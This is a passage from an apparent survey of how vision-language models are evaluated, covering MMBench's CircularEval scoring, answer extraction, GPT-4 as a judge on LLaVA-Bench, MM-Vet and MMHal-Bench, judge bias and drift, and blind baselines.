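| OpenFlamingo v2 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 28.9 |
| VisualGLM-6B | 36.1 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| CogVLM-Chat-17B | 62.4 | 78.0 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.5 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 67.2 | 75.8 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4V | 74.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 |

OpenFlamingo looks mediocre with a single pass, but it does no better than chance under CircularEval. CircularEval also widens the gap between the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 from 2.1 to 4.7 points. The scoring rule can even change which of two models ranks higher, since CogVLM scores above the larger LLaVA-1.5 with a single pass but below it under CircularEval.

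A model that fails one rotation may be unable to answer the question, or it may be able to answer it but not reliably. For LLaVA-1.5, the expected and actual single-pass scores nearly match, so lucky guesses can explain almost the whole difference between the two rules. VisualGLM's single-pass score is about 10 points higher than guessing would explain. It seems to have some ability to answer those questions but to choose wrong answers when the options move. This calculation is rough, because a preference for a letter that is often correct in the original order would also raise a model's single-pass score.

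A small drop in a model's consistency can lower its MMBench score enough to look like a large loss of ability. If a model had an independent 95 percent chance of picking the right option on each pass, it would get 81 percent of the four-option items right on all four passes. At 90 percent per pass, it would get only 66 percent. A researcher who finds a lower MMBench score after changing a model should therefore also check the single-pass score. If that score has hardly changed, the model has probably become less consistent but kept most of its knowledge.

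Choosing an option and producing its letter also seem to be partly separate steps inside a model. Palacios and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three models, using questions from MMBench and three other benchmarks. By the middle layers, the classifiers were about as accurate as the full model. In a related experiment with shuffled options, the middle layers grouped examples by what the picture showed, and the later layers regrouped them by the letter of the correct option. Damage to the late layers could therefore lower a model's MMBench score while leaving much of its understanding of the image intact.

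Newer models may be less sensitive to the order of options. When *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, shuffled the options, accuracy changed by only 0.33 points and the ranking of the models stayed the same. However, average accuracy can also stay the same if as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and CircularEval would penalize those changes.

### From free text to a letter

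Many models don't answer with a letter even when the options have letters, so Liu and colleagues first use a program with fixed rules to look for a letter in the answer. If that fails, GPT-4 receives the question, the options and the model's answer, and returns the letter of the option closest in meaning. For example, it should match "a cute teddy bear" with the option "teddy bear". Liu and colleagues instruct it to compare only the literal meanings and to return "Z" if no option fits.

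The second step makes a large difference for some models. The rules could match only 65 percent of VisualGLM's answers to a choice, and using GPT-4 for the rest raised its single-pass accuracy by 23 points, from 39.9 to 63.1 percent. Qwen-VL-Plus gained 15 points. The LLaVA models gained almost nothing because the rules could already match more than 99 percent of their answers.

To check GPT-4's choices, volunteers read about 420 answers that the rules could not match to a letter. GPT-4 chose the same letter as the volunteers for 91.5 percent of them, GPT-3.5 for about 85 percent, and the small open model InternLM2-7B for 87 percent. GPT-4's disagreements with the volunteers affect few scores because the rules handle most answers without it. The rules failed on about 8 percent of GPT-4V's answers, so an error rate of 8.5 percent on those would affect roughly 0.7 percent of all its answers.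 For VisualGLM, the same calculation gives 3 percent.

Studies use different extractors. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) uses GPT-3.5 for MMBench, while Saxena and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for the answers that the rules couldn't parse, which were 0.4 percent of answers across all their benchmarks. The choice of language model seems to matter little. When Liu and colleagues tried four extractor models, VisualGLM's CircularEval score varied by 1.4 points, and the scores of the best proprietary models varied by at most 0.3 points.

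Leaving out the second step matters much more, lowering the CircularEval score of Qwen-VL-Plus from 62.9 to 43.7 percent. As on VQAv2, a change in a model's style of answering can then look like a severe loss of ability. An extractor prevents this, but it also hides a real loss if the model can no longer follow an instruction to reply with a letter.

Rosenthal and colleagues used no extractor, so they marked "A." wrong when the correct answer was "A". They tested seven models on the same options in 48 layouts, combining four kinds of labels (such as capital letters or numbers), four kinds of punctuation and three kinds of separators. Rotating the options removed the bias towards particular positions but not the effects of the layout. On MMBench, the same model came first throughout, but the lower ranks shifted.

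The most extreme results came from another dataset, A-OKVQA, where LLaVA-1.5 scored 79.1 percent with labels like "A." and 12.3 percent with labels like "(a)". Rosenthal and colleagues attribute such drops largely to how models split text into tokens. A bracket and a letter can merge into one token, so the letter never appears as a separate token in the prompt.

Only 13.9 percent of LLaVA-1.5's answers in the second layout were valid labels, and most of those were correct. The model therefore scored low mainly because it failed to give the label in the required form, and an extractor might have recovered many of its answers.

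The effects on MMBench were smaller. When Rosenthal and colleagues replaced the benchmark's usual prompt layout with one that had worked best for each model on another dataset, the changes in score ranged from −3.3 to +2.9 points. Differences this large matter in a before-and-after comparison, so both tests should use exactly the same prompt.

On two of three other datasets, ranking models by multiple choice agreed moderately with ranking them by free answers, but on the third, A-OKVQA, the two rankings were almost unrelated. A model that is good at picking the right option may be much worse at producing the answer itself.

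### How models helped to filter the questions

Liu and colleagues used language models to find questions that can be answered without the image. They gave the text alone to GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and Qwen-Max, and checked by hand the questions that more than half of these models got right. To find questions with errors, they ran five vision-language models, including GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5-13B, and checked the questions that all five got wrong. They removed a question only if a person confirmed the fault. They found faulty questions in other benchmarks, such as MME, with the same procedure.

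The search for errors misses a question with a wrong reference answer if one of the five models chooses that answer, because nobody then checks the question. It stays in the benchmark and gives that model a point it didn't earn.

After the filtering, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the test questions without the images, and it scored 2.9 percent. They describe this as the level of random guessing, which fits the range of 1 to 3 percent calculated above. But GPT-4 had helped choose which questions to remove, so the benchmark contains fewer questions that it can answer without the images. The result is weak evidence about other models, which may have different knowledge or make different guesses. A fairer test would use a language model that had no part in the filtering.

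The score is also surprisingly low for a model that guesses consistently, which should get about a quarter of the four-option questions right. The filter may have removed many of the questions GPT-4 would have guessed correctly, or GPT-4 may have changed its guess from one rotation to the next. It may also have refused to choose without an image. The overall score doesn't show which of these happened.

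### Versions, hidden answers and the Chinese edition

The first version of MMBench appeared in July 2023, and version 1.1 followed in April 2024. Liu and colleagues say the new version has better data quality but don't list the changes. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model scored 64.3 percent on the original version, according to the paper that introduced it, and 62.5 percent on the development split of version 1.1.

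Papers don't always make clear which version of MMBench they used. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists MMBench as having 2,948 questions instead of 3,217, which suggests that more than one version is still in use.

About 60 percent of the questions are in the test split, whose answers are secret. This makes it harder to train a model on the answers, though the questions and images are public. It also prevents researchers from checking which test questions a model got right before and after a change, so they need the development split for that. For some abilities, the development split has only about 50 questions, so a single question changes the ability's score by 2 points.

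MMBench-CN contains the same questions in Chinese. GPT-4 translated them, and people checked the translations. Because the images stay the same, a difference between a model's English and Chinese scores mainly reflects language. InstructBLIP-13B fell from 39.8 percent in English to 13.7 in Chinese, and LLaVA-1.5-7B from 63.4 to 56.9. The best model at the time, InternLM-XComposer2, lost only 1 point.

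The Chinese edition can therefore help researchers check whether further training has made a model's Chinese worse. Fine-tuning a bilingual model only on English data, for example, could do this without changing its English score.

### Refusals and stronger language models

Some models refuse to answer certain questions, and MMBench counts a refusal as an error. GPT-4V refused on 1.8 percent of passes, Gemini-Pro-V on 1.6 percent and Qwen-VL-Max on 0.1 percent. About three-quarters of the questions that GPT-4V refused involved recognizing a celebrity. Gemini's refusals had no obvious pattern.

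CircularEval increases the penalty for refusing to answer because a single refusal fails the whole item. To estimate the largest possible effect, Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores as if the models had answered every refused question correctly. Gemini's score rose from 70.2 to 72.6 and GPT-4V's from 74.3 to 76.2. Qwen-VL-Max gained only 0.1 points, reaching 75.5, so GPT-4V would have overtaken it.

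A safety measure that stops a model from naming people can lower its MMBench score even if the model recognizes them as well as before. Most of the decline would appear in the celebrity recognition category, where a researcher could read the answers to tell refusals from wrong names.

The choice of language model also affects the scores, including those for perception. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA with the same image encoder and the same multimodal training data:

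| Language model | Overall | Coarse perception | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 63.4 | 70.0 | 33.2 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | 66.9 | 73.1 | 35.9 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion parameters | 72.3 | 78.3 | 46.2 |

Logical reasoning improved by 13 points and relation reasoning by about as much, as one would expect from a better language model. But coarse perception rose by 8 points too, even though the encoder was the same. The label "perception" describes what a question is about, and the language model can still affect the answer. If a developer replaces both the encoder and the language model, a stronger language model could raise the perception score enough to hide a weaker encoder.

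### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In Liu and colleagues' 2024 tests, the best score on the test split was 78.1 percent. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists eight results for recent models on the English MMBench, seven of which are between 86.1 and 89.5 percent. None of the Chinese scores is more than 3 points below its English counterpart.

Small models have also reached this level. In Saxena and colleagues' study, Molmo 2 got 88.3 percent with 4 billion parameters and 87.9 with 8 billion. If the researchers did count each rotation as a separate question, these scores are probably higher than they would be under CircularEval. Even so, MMBench can't do much to separate the strongest models when so many score within a few points of each other.

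The best of these scores are about 10 points below the maximum, but even a perfect model might not gain all 10. Liu and colleagues report no human score and don't estimate how many reference answers are still wrong after filtering. The filtering should have brought MMBench's error rate below the 9 percent that Roger and colleagues found in their GQA sample. But if even 3 percent of the answers are wrong, a perfect model would still lose about 3 of the 10 points.

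## Open-ended answers graded by GPT-4: LLaVA-Bench

LLaVA-Bench tests whether a model can write a good answer itself, which is closer to how people use these models than picking one from a list, as in MMBench. Some questions can be answered with a single fact, while others, such as "Describe this photo in detail," require a paragraph. No answer key could list every good description of a photograph, so Liu and colleagues, who developed LLaVA, used GPT-4 as a judge, a model that grades another model's answers. GPT-4 also helps to score MMBench, but only by matching answers to options.

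### One mark for four qualities

The judge considers an answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. It then gives one overall mark from 1 to 10 and explains it. The four qualities have no set weights, so readers can't tell from the mark alone whether an answer lost points for being wrong or too short.

This makes the mark different from a measure of correctness. If the question is where a photograph was taken, "at an airport" may be true but less helpful than an answer that also names the city. A long, relevant answer with one false detail may get a higher mark than a short answer with no false details. *RLHF-V* (2023), which trains models on human corrections, uses LLaVA-Bench to test helpfulness and other benchmarks to test hallucination.

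### How the relative score works

The original judge was a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text, so a written description had to take the place of the image. Each item goes through four steps:

1. The benchmark supplies a description of the image. For COCO photographs, this consists of captions and a list of object positions. For the In-the-Wild images, it is a long description written by a person.
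2. The tested model receives the image and the question, and writes an answer.
3. GPT-4 receives the description and the question, and writes a reference answer.
4. GPT-4, now as the judge, receives the question, the description and both answers, and marks each answer from 1 to 10.

The reference answer is therefore not an answer key, as it is in the other four tests. It is a competing answer, and the judge marks it too. The relative score compares the two sets of marks:

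$$\text{Relative score} = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the mark for the model's answer to question $i$, $r_i$ is the mark for the reference answer, and $N$ is the number of questions. Suppose a model gets 6, 8 and 7 on three questions, and the reference answers get 9, 8 and 8. The model's relative score is 100 × 21/25 = 84.

GPT-4 grades the reference answers again for every model it evaluates, and the marks it gives them can change. If it had given the last reference answer a 7 instead of an 8, the model's score would have risen to 87.5, even though the model's own marks were the same. The score also can't fall to zero, because the lowest mark is 1. If the reference answers average 8.5, a model given all 1s still scores about 12.

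Liu and colleagues call the reference an "approximate theoretical upper bound" because GPT-4 writes it from an accurate description of the image. But a model that receives the image can mention things the description leaves out, and the judge may rate its answer higher. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained LLaVA to write answers that people prefer. Two sizes of the resulting model, LLaVA-RLHF, scored 109.5 and 110.1 on complex reasoning questions. A score of 100 means the judge gave the model's answers the same total marks as GPT-4's, though some answers from either model could be wrong.

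### COCO and In-the-Wild

The COCO version has 30 photographs and 90 questions, with one question of each type per photograph: conversation, detailed description and complex reasoning. Liu and colleagues produced the questions in the same way as LLaVA's training examples. LLaVA scored 85.1 after training on all three types of example, 73.8 after training only on conversations, and 21.5 without this training. Much of the rise from 21.5 may come from LLaVA learning to write the kind of answer GPT-4 writes, since GPT-4 helped write the training examples, wrote the reference answers and graded LLaVA's answers.

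The In-the-Wild version has a more varied set of 24 images, with 60 questions, some of which require reading small print or knowing about brands. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, and papers don't always specify which one they used. Sun and colleagues' results are probably for the COCO version, because the original LLaVA scores between 81 and 85 in their comparison, well above its In-the-Wild results.

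The table shows the 2023 In-the-Wild results. The number after "±" is the standard deviation over three repetitions.

| Model | Conversation | Detailed description | Complex reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 19.3 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.5 | 19.1 ± 0.7 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 54.6 ± 1.4 | 29.1 ± 1.2 | 32.9 ± 0.7 | 38.1 ± 1.0 |
| LLaVA, new answers each time | 57.3 ± 1.9 | 52.5 ± 6.3 | 81.7 ± 1.8 | 67.3 ± 2.0 |
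| LLaVA, same answers marked three times | 58.8 ± 0.6 | 49.2 ± 0.8 | 81.4 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.3 |

LLaVA's overall score varied by 2.0 points when it generated new answers for each run, but by only 0.3 points when GPT-4 graded the same set of answers three times. Most of the variation therefore came from the model rather than the judge, although three repetitions are few. Consistent grades can still be biased, for example if the judge always scores long answers higher.

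BLIP-2 nearly matched LLaVA in conversation but scored far lower on the other two question types. BLIP-2 tends to answer briefly. When asked what was unusual about a picture of a man ironing on a taxi, it wrote only that a man was sitting on the back of a yellow cab. Its low scores on questions that call for longer answers may therefore reflect its brevity as well as its vision.

LLaVA did best on complex reasoning, which sounds like the hardest type. One training question of this type, about a picture of a group loading luggage into a car, is "What challenges do these people face?" A model that recognizes the people, the luggage and the car can write several sensible sentences from general knowledge without identifying much else in the picture. Describing a picture in detail relies less on general knowledge.

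### Answers that the judge can't check

One In-the-Wild photograph shows an open refrigerator with strawberries, blueberries and several yogurts. When asked whether the refrigerator contained strawberry-flavored yogurt, LLaVA answered yes. Liu and colleagues count this as an error because none of the yogurt was strawberry-flavored. They suggest that LLaVA sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches", recognizing the parts but not how they relate to each other.

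The example also shows a problem with grading from text. The written description lists a large non-fat yogurt, a blueberry cup, and a third yogurt of unknown flavor. A judge that has only this text can't rule out that the third is strawberry, so it can't be certain that LLaVA's answer is wrong.

The opposite problem arises when a model reports a true detail that the description lacks. The refrigerator's description mentions a carton of milk but no expiry date. If a model read the date correctly, the judge might think it was made up. The COCO version probably has this problem more often, because captions and object lists leave out much of what is in a photograph.

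The best evidence on missing details comes from MMHal-Bench, a similar test that focuses on hallucination. *RLHF-V* reports that GPT-4 can't reliably detect hallucinations there because the text annotations are incomplete. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) describes a manual check in which the researchers disagreed with about 20 percent of the judge's scores. GPT-4 had accepted some hallucinations, rejected some valid answers and often underrated helpfulness. The check covered answers that commonly won or lost in their experiments, so the rate among all answers could differ. The In-the-Wild descriptions are very detailed, which should make such errors less common on LLaVA-Bench.

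A fluent false answer can benefit from the same gap. Dastmalchi, An and colleagues report in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) that LLaVA-1.5 described potted plants and a handbag that weren't in the picture of the man ironing on a taxi. A description doesn't normally list what is absent from an image, so a text-only judge would have no firm reason to reject the handbag. It could more easily catch a contradiction, such as LLaVA-1.5's statement that the moving taxi was parked.

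Sun and colleagues give an example in which an unsupported detail makes an answer look better. The question asks where a photograph was taken, and the correct answer is an airport in Houston, which one can infer from a sign welcoming visitors to the city. LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and said that the sign gave the airport's name. Houston has more than one airport, and the sign doesn't show which one this is. Sun and colleagues still present this answer as more helpful than the shorter ones.

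An answer can get a higher mark just for being longer. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 expand answers without changing their intent. On a scale from 1 to 5, the marks rose by an average of 0.6 points when the judge was GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and by 0.75 when it was Gemini. Some of the gain may not be bias, because some expanded answers may have been clearer or more complete.

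The same preference may partly explain GPT-4V's high score on LLaVA-Bench. In *Why is GPT4V exceeding high on LLaVA bench?*, Yhyu13 asked why it scored above 90, far ahead of other models. A reply from OpenBMB, the group behind one of those models, listed average answer lengths of 181 words for GPT-4V and 124 and 110 words for two competitors. The reply also suggested that GPT-4 prefers its own style. These are informed guesses, and no experiment distinguishes them from the simpler explanation that GPT-4V gave better answers.

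Answer length is a serious problem when comparing a model before and after a change. Sun and colleagues observed that training on human preferences often makes answers longer, and that longer answers tend to contain more hallucinations, so they added a length penalty to their training. Without a control for length, a change could raise a model's LLaVA-Bench score while making its statements less reliable.

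### The Vision-Flan experiments

Some of the strongest evidence about what LLaVA-Bench measures comes from Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Flan*. They trained Vision-Flan Base, a model with LLaVA-1.5's architecture, on 187 tasks from academic datasets, most of which have short answers. They then made Vision-Flan Chat by training the Base model further on only 1,000 of LLaVA's GPT-4-written examples.

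In a separate experiment, they replaced Vicuna, the language model inside each of these models, with LLaMA 2 Chat. LLaMA 2 Chat has the same architecture, so it could receive the visual tokens, but it had no training in interpreting them.

| Model | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 70.8 | 38.7 | 75.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.7 | 66.7 | 83.6 |
| Vision-Flan Base | 38.5 | 69.8 | 85.9 |
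| Vision-Flan Chat | 78.3 | 67.6 | 86.1 |
| Vision-Flan Base with LLaMA 2 Chat | 69.9 | 47.2 | 66.1 |
| Vision-Flan Chat with LLaMA 2 Chat | 74.6 | 47.0 | 65.8 |

LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 have nearly equal scores on LLaVA-Bench but are 28 points apart on MMBench. This comparison may mix model sizes, because the table lists both models at 13 billion parameters, but LLaVA's MMBench score of 38.7 is also the published score of its smaller 7-billion-parameter version. LLaVA was also known to converse well but do badly on tests that require short answers, so the two models could have been about equally good at open-ended answers, with LLaVA-1.5 much better at multiple choice.

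The effect of the 1,000 examples is harder to attribute to better vision. They raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 38.5 to 78.3, while the MMBench score fell slightly and the POPE score hardly changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that such examples mainly teach a model to write in a format that people and GPT-4 prefer. Training on more of them lowered the LLaVA-Bench score and made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked about absent objects.

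Replacing Vision-Flan Base's language model raised its LLaVA-Bench score from 38.5 to 69.9 but lowered its MMBench score by almost a third. Its POPE score fell to 66.1, close to the F1 of 66.7 that a model gets by always answering "yes". Someone who looked only at LLaVA-Bench would conclude that the replacement had greatly improved the model.

After the replacement, Vision-Flan Chat kept 95 percent of its performance on LLaVA-Bench, 76 percent on POPE and 70 percent on MMBench. A researcher who ran only LLaVA-Bench could have reported that the change did little harm.

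Xu and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-Bench relies more on the language model's priors than on a strong understanding of the image. The large drops on the other tests fit this explanation, but some of those drops may come from the form of the answers. For instance, the researchers score POPE by matching text, and LLaMA 2 Chat may have phrased its answers differently. Another of their experiments partly avoids this problem. In a model trained only on image captions, the same change of language model raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 32.4 to 59.2, without any sign of better vision, as MMBench stayed at about 45.

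Two of their tables also provide an accidental check on LLaVA-Bench's stability, because they appear to include the same model, trained with the language model left unchanged. Its MMBench, POPE and MME scores are identical in both tables, but its LLaVA-Bench score is 39.1 in one and 41.6 in the other. Generating new answers or grading the same answers again could explain the difference.

### MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench

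Two other tests from 2023 use GPT-4 to grade free-form answers but define the task more narrowly. *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 200 images and 218 questions that test combinations of six abilities: recognition, knowledge, reading text, spatial awareness, writing and mathematics. For example, explaining a visual joke takes recognition, knowledge of humor and writing.

In MM-Vet, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with a reference answer and marks its correctness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The score is the average mark times 100. It doesn't depend on how well another model answered, so it can't exceed 100.

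Seven worked examples show the judge how to give partial credit. In one, an equation has the solutions −1 and −5, and an answer that gives only −1 gets 0.5. In another, about a meme on the misleading names of Iceland and Greenland, an answer that explains only the names gets 0.4, and one that also explains the remark about trust issues gets 1.0. Longer answers can score higher here too, but the reference answer determines which additional points count.

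Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4's marks varied even at temperature 0, which should make its output as predictable as possible, so they graded every set of answers five times. The total score usually varied by 0.1 to 0.6 points. *MM-Vet v2* (2024), an updated version of their benchmark, reports the same problem and also uses five gradings.

The Vision-Flan results suggest that MM-Vet is less sensitive to style. The 1,000 examples raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 40 points but the MM-Vet score by fewer than 5, from 33.4 to 38.0. However, LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 also scored similarly on MM-Vet, at 33.4 and 35.4.

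Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench to penalize hallucinations in answers to realistic, open-ended questions. They considered POPE's yes-or-no format too simple, because a model's POPE results sometimes didn't match the descriptions it wrote. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, 12 for each of eight types, which include attributes, counting, spatial relations and descriptions of the whole image. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and rates it from 0 to 6. The benchmark also measures the share of answers that contain a hallucination.

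Some questions contain a false assumption. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the question is about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but nobody is riding it. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman. LLaVA-RLHF answered that the motorcycle was parked and that the image didn't provide enough information, but added that the rider could be a man or a woman. That answer avoids the main error without clearly rejecting the assumption. A grader using a scale with several levels can give it partial credit, which exact match doesn't allow.

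Sun and colleagues chose questions for MMHal-Bench that were hard for the original LLaVA with 13 billion parameters, which puts that model at a disadvantage in comparisons with others. *Attention Reallocation* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce hallucination, reports higher ratings for LLaVA-1.5 on seven of the eight question types, but each rating is an average over only 12 questions.

### When the judge receives the image

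A judge that can see the image does not have to grade from a description alone. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* took this approach for MMHal-Bench by using GPT-4o, a later model that accepts images. It kept the same reference information, instructions and scale, and changed only the judge and its access to the image.

Studies of hallucination often use a different version of LLaVA-Bench, in which GPT-4V receives the image and marks accuracy and detail separately, each on a 10-point scale. This version has the same name and images but no relative score, so a 6.8 for accuracy can't be converted into a relative score of 68.

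Separate marks for accuracy and detail make the results easier to interpret. A method that makes a model more cautious may raise its accuracy but lower its detail, and a single mark could hide both changes. *Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which edits a model's weights to reduce hallucination, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 5.89 to 6.53 and its detail from 5.02 to 5.59. Dastmalchi and colleagues instead correct the model's internal states as it writes, and report that accuracy rose from 6.79 to 7.08 and detail from 6.33 to 6.75.

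The marks don't carry over from one study to another, even for models that nobody has changed:

| Unmodified model | Accuracy, 2024 study | Accuracy, 2026 study | Detail, 2024 study | Detail, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.89 | 6.79 | 5.02 | 6.33 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 4.11 | 5.54 | 4.07 | 5.58 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 5.96 | 6.48 | 4.52 | 6.26 |

For LLaVA-1.5, the difference between the studies is larger than the improvement from either method. mPLUG-Owl2 also scores slightly higher than LLaVA-1.5 on accuracy in the first study but lower in the second. Possible causes include different instructions, answer lengths and versions of GPT-4V.

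Dastmalchi and colleagues describe the judge as comparing the original model's answer with the corrected one. If both answers are in the same prompt, the original's mark can also depend on how good the corrected answer is. In that case, each study's marks are useful mainly for comparing the two models graded together.

### How well judges agree with people

Chen and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as judges on questions from 14 datasets. Six of the researchers independently graded answers, and the study compared the models' judgments with theirs. GPT-4V was the best judge, but its agreement with people depended on the task:

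| Task | Measure | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking one answer from 1 to 5 | Correlation with human marks | 0.490 | 0.304 |
| Choosing the better of two answers, ties allowed | Agreement | 63.6% | 50.9% |
| Choosing the better of two answers, no ties | Agreement | 77.3% | 61.5% |

Random choice would give 50 percent agreement in the last row. A correlation of 0.49 is moderate. It ranged from 0.645 on questions about charts to 0.185 on questions from Mind2Web, a dataset of website tasks. People disagree about marks, so even an ideal judge wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. Gemini's marks clustered around 4, so good and bad answers got similar marks.

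When asked instead whether GPT-4V's marks were acceptable, people agreed with about 70 percent of them. This standard is easier to meet than independently giving the same mark, since a person who chose a 3 may still accept a 4 as reasonable.

GPT-4V was also less consistent on single answers than Liu and colleagues' results might suggest. Over six repetitions, it gave the same mark more than half the time for only 61 percent of the answers. Chen and colleagues used a higher temperature, which makes output more variable. Averaging over 60 questions also makes scores more stable because random errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove biases toward length or style.

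One experiment is closer to the original LLaVA-Bench procedure. On about a tenth of the data, the judge received either a detailed description written by GPT-4V in place of the image or no visual information. GPT-4V's marks correlated with human marks at 0.435 with the description and 0.299 with no visual information. A good description therefore seems to provide much of the information needed for marking.

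For pairs without ties, by contrast, GPT-4V chose the same answer as people 87.8 percent of the time with the description and 86.8 percent with only the text of the question and answers. So it could usually predict which answer people preferred without knowing what was in the picture. LLaVA-Bench also gives its judge two answers side by side, so its scores may depend a good deal on how the answers read.

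In the marking task, GPT-3.5, Mixtral and LLaMA 2 all agreed less with people when they had the description, although Chen and colleagues say that descriptions significantly improve judging by language models. A weaker judge may fail to use a long description properly, so one can't replace GPT-4 with a cheaper model and assume that the marks are still comparable.

The study also found that GPT-4V slightly preferred its own answers. On LLaVA-Bench, such a preference could raise the marks of the GPT-4 reference answers and lower every model's relative score. It could also favor models trained on GPT-4's writing, such as LLaVA, over models trained on short human answers.

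There is less evidence about agreement on the particular benchmarks. Sun and colleagues say that MMHal-Bench's results align well with human evaluation, especially when the scores penalize hallucination more heavily. However, about a fifth of the scores did not match the judgments in the later manual check. Both findings can be true if errors on individual answers partly cancel out in a model's average.

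*LLaVA-Critic* (2025) introduces an open vision-language model trained to grade answers, as an alternative to proprietary judges. The grading prompts in its training data come from seven benchmarks with GPT judges, including LLaVA-Bench In-the-Wild, MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of an open judge, which makes results easier to reproduce, but its marks may still have GPT-4's biases if it learned from GPT-4's judgments. Proprietary judges remain in use, as Dastmalchi and colleagues' 2026 study shows.

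### When the judge changes

OpenAI can change or withdraw the GPT models used as judges. Direct comparisons of LLaVA-Bench scores under successive versions of GPT-4 are hard to find, and the clearest case involves a different benchmark, MM-Vet.

In *Score change*, a discussion on the page of MM-Vet's online grading service, jh-parking reported that LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters first received its published score of 31.1, but the same saved answers received about 28.3 a few weeks later. The reply said that the copy of GPT-4 hosted on Microsoft's Azure appeared to have problems, and recommended OpenAI's own copy or the newer GPT-4 Turbo.

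Nobody in the discussion established the cause, but the fall of 2.8 points is several times larger than the 0.1 to 0.6 points by which scores usually varied when Yu and colleagues repeated the grading. The service was supposed to be using the same dated version, gpt-4-0613, so recording the version's name may not guarantee comparable marks. If someone had compressed the vision-language model between the two gradings, the drop would have looked like damage from compression.

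The relative score partly protects LLaVA-Bench from a change of judge, because the judge marks the reference answers at the same time. If a new judge lowers all marks by 10 percent, the ratio stays the same. But if it takes one point off every mark, the score of a model that averages 7 against a reference average of 9 falls from 77.8 to 75.0. A judge that gives long answers less credit than its predecessor did can also change the order of models. If the new GPT-4 wrote new reference answers, the standard of comparison would change too.

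The safest procedure is to save the original model's answers and have one judge grade them together with the changed model's answers, several times. This also works after a company has withdrawn the old judge, although the new scores won't reproduce the published one. Reporting the average length of both sets of answers would help readers see when a gain comes mainly from longer answers.

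## Scores earned without looking, and scores earned by training on the test's own data

Part of a model's score on a visual test may come from the text of the questions alone. The model's dependence on the image, $D$, is the gap between its ordinary score $S$ and its blind baseline, or blind score, $S_{\text{blind}}$:

$$D = S - S_{\text{blind}}$$

According to *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scores 65.0 percent on MMBench with the images and 19.5 percent without them, so its $D$ is 45.5 points.

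This gap can overstate the role of vision, because some models refuse to answer when there is no picture, and a refusal counts as an error. On SEED, another multiple-choice benchmark, the language model GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.1 percent from text alone, below the 24.3 percent expected from random guessing. With two worked examples in the prompt, which make refusals rarer, it scored 26.8 percent.

### Wording, knowledge and memory

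A model can answer correctly without the image because the wording reveals the answer, because the model learned the relevant fact in training, or because it memorized the test item.

The question "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" contains its own answer. Wording can also help a model less directly, through a language prior.

A model can answer "What is the capital of Nebraska?" from world knowledge alone, even if the question comes with a map. *DatBench* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What color is the toilet?" A model without the image reasoned that most toilets are white, and the reference answer was white.

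Memorized items are the hardest to identify. In one case from 2024, 16 of 22 language models correctly answered a question that seemed impossible to answer without its picture. The most likely explanation is that the question and its answer were in their training data.

The 2024 study also estimated how much a model had memorized during its training on images. It compared the model's blind score with the score of the language model inside it before that training, $S_{\text{LLM}}$:

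$$L = \max(0,\ S_{\text{blind}} - S_{\text{LLM}})$$

For LLaVA-1.5 on MMBench, $L$ is 19.5 − 10.3 = 9.2 points. But training on images can raise a blind score without memorizing, for instance by teaching the model to pick an option instead of refusing. Averaged over six benchmarks, Monkey-Chat's blind score was 14.2 points above that of its language model, Qwen-7B. When Qwen-7B got two worked examples in the prompt, its average rose from 25.3 to 35.4, which cut the gap to 4.1 points. Most of the apparent leakage was therefore probably a difference in how the two models answered.

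On MMBench, training on multiple-choice questions could also teach a blind model to guess the same answer however the options are ordered, which helps its score because CircularEval gives credit only when the model picks the correct answer in every order.

### How a high blind baseline hides damage

Suppose that damage removes a fraction $d$ of what the image contributes to a score, and that the model falls back on guessing from the text. Its retention is then

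$$R = 1 - d \cdot \frac{S - S_{\text{blind}}}{S}$$

Suppose a model scores 80 with the images and 60 without them. If it lost half of what it gains from the images, it would still score 70, or 87.5 percent of its original score. If it couldn't use the images at all, it would keep 75 percent. If its score without images were 0, losing half of that gain would halve its score.

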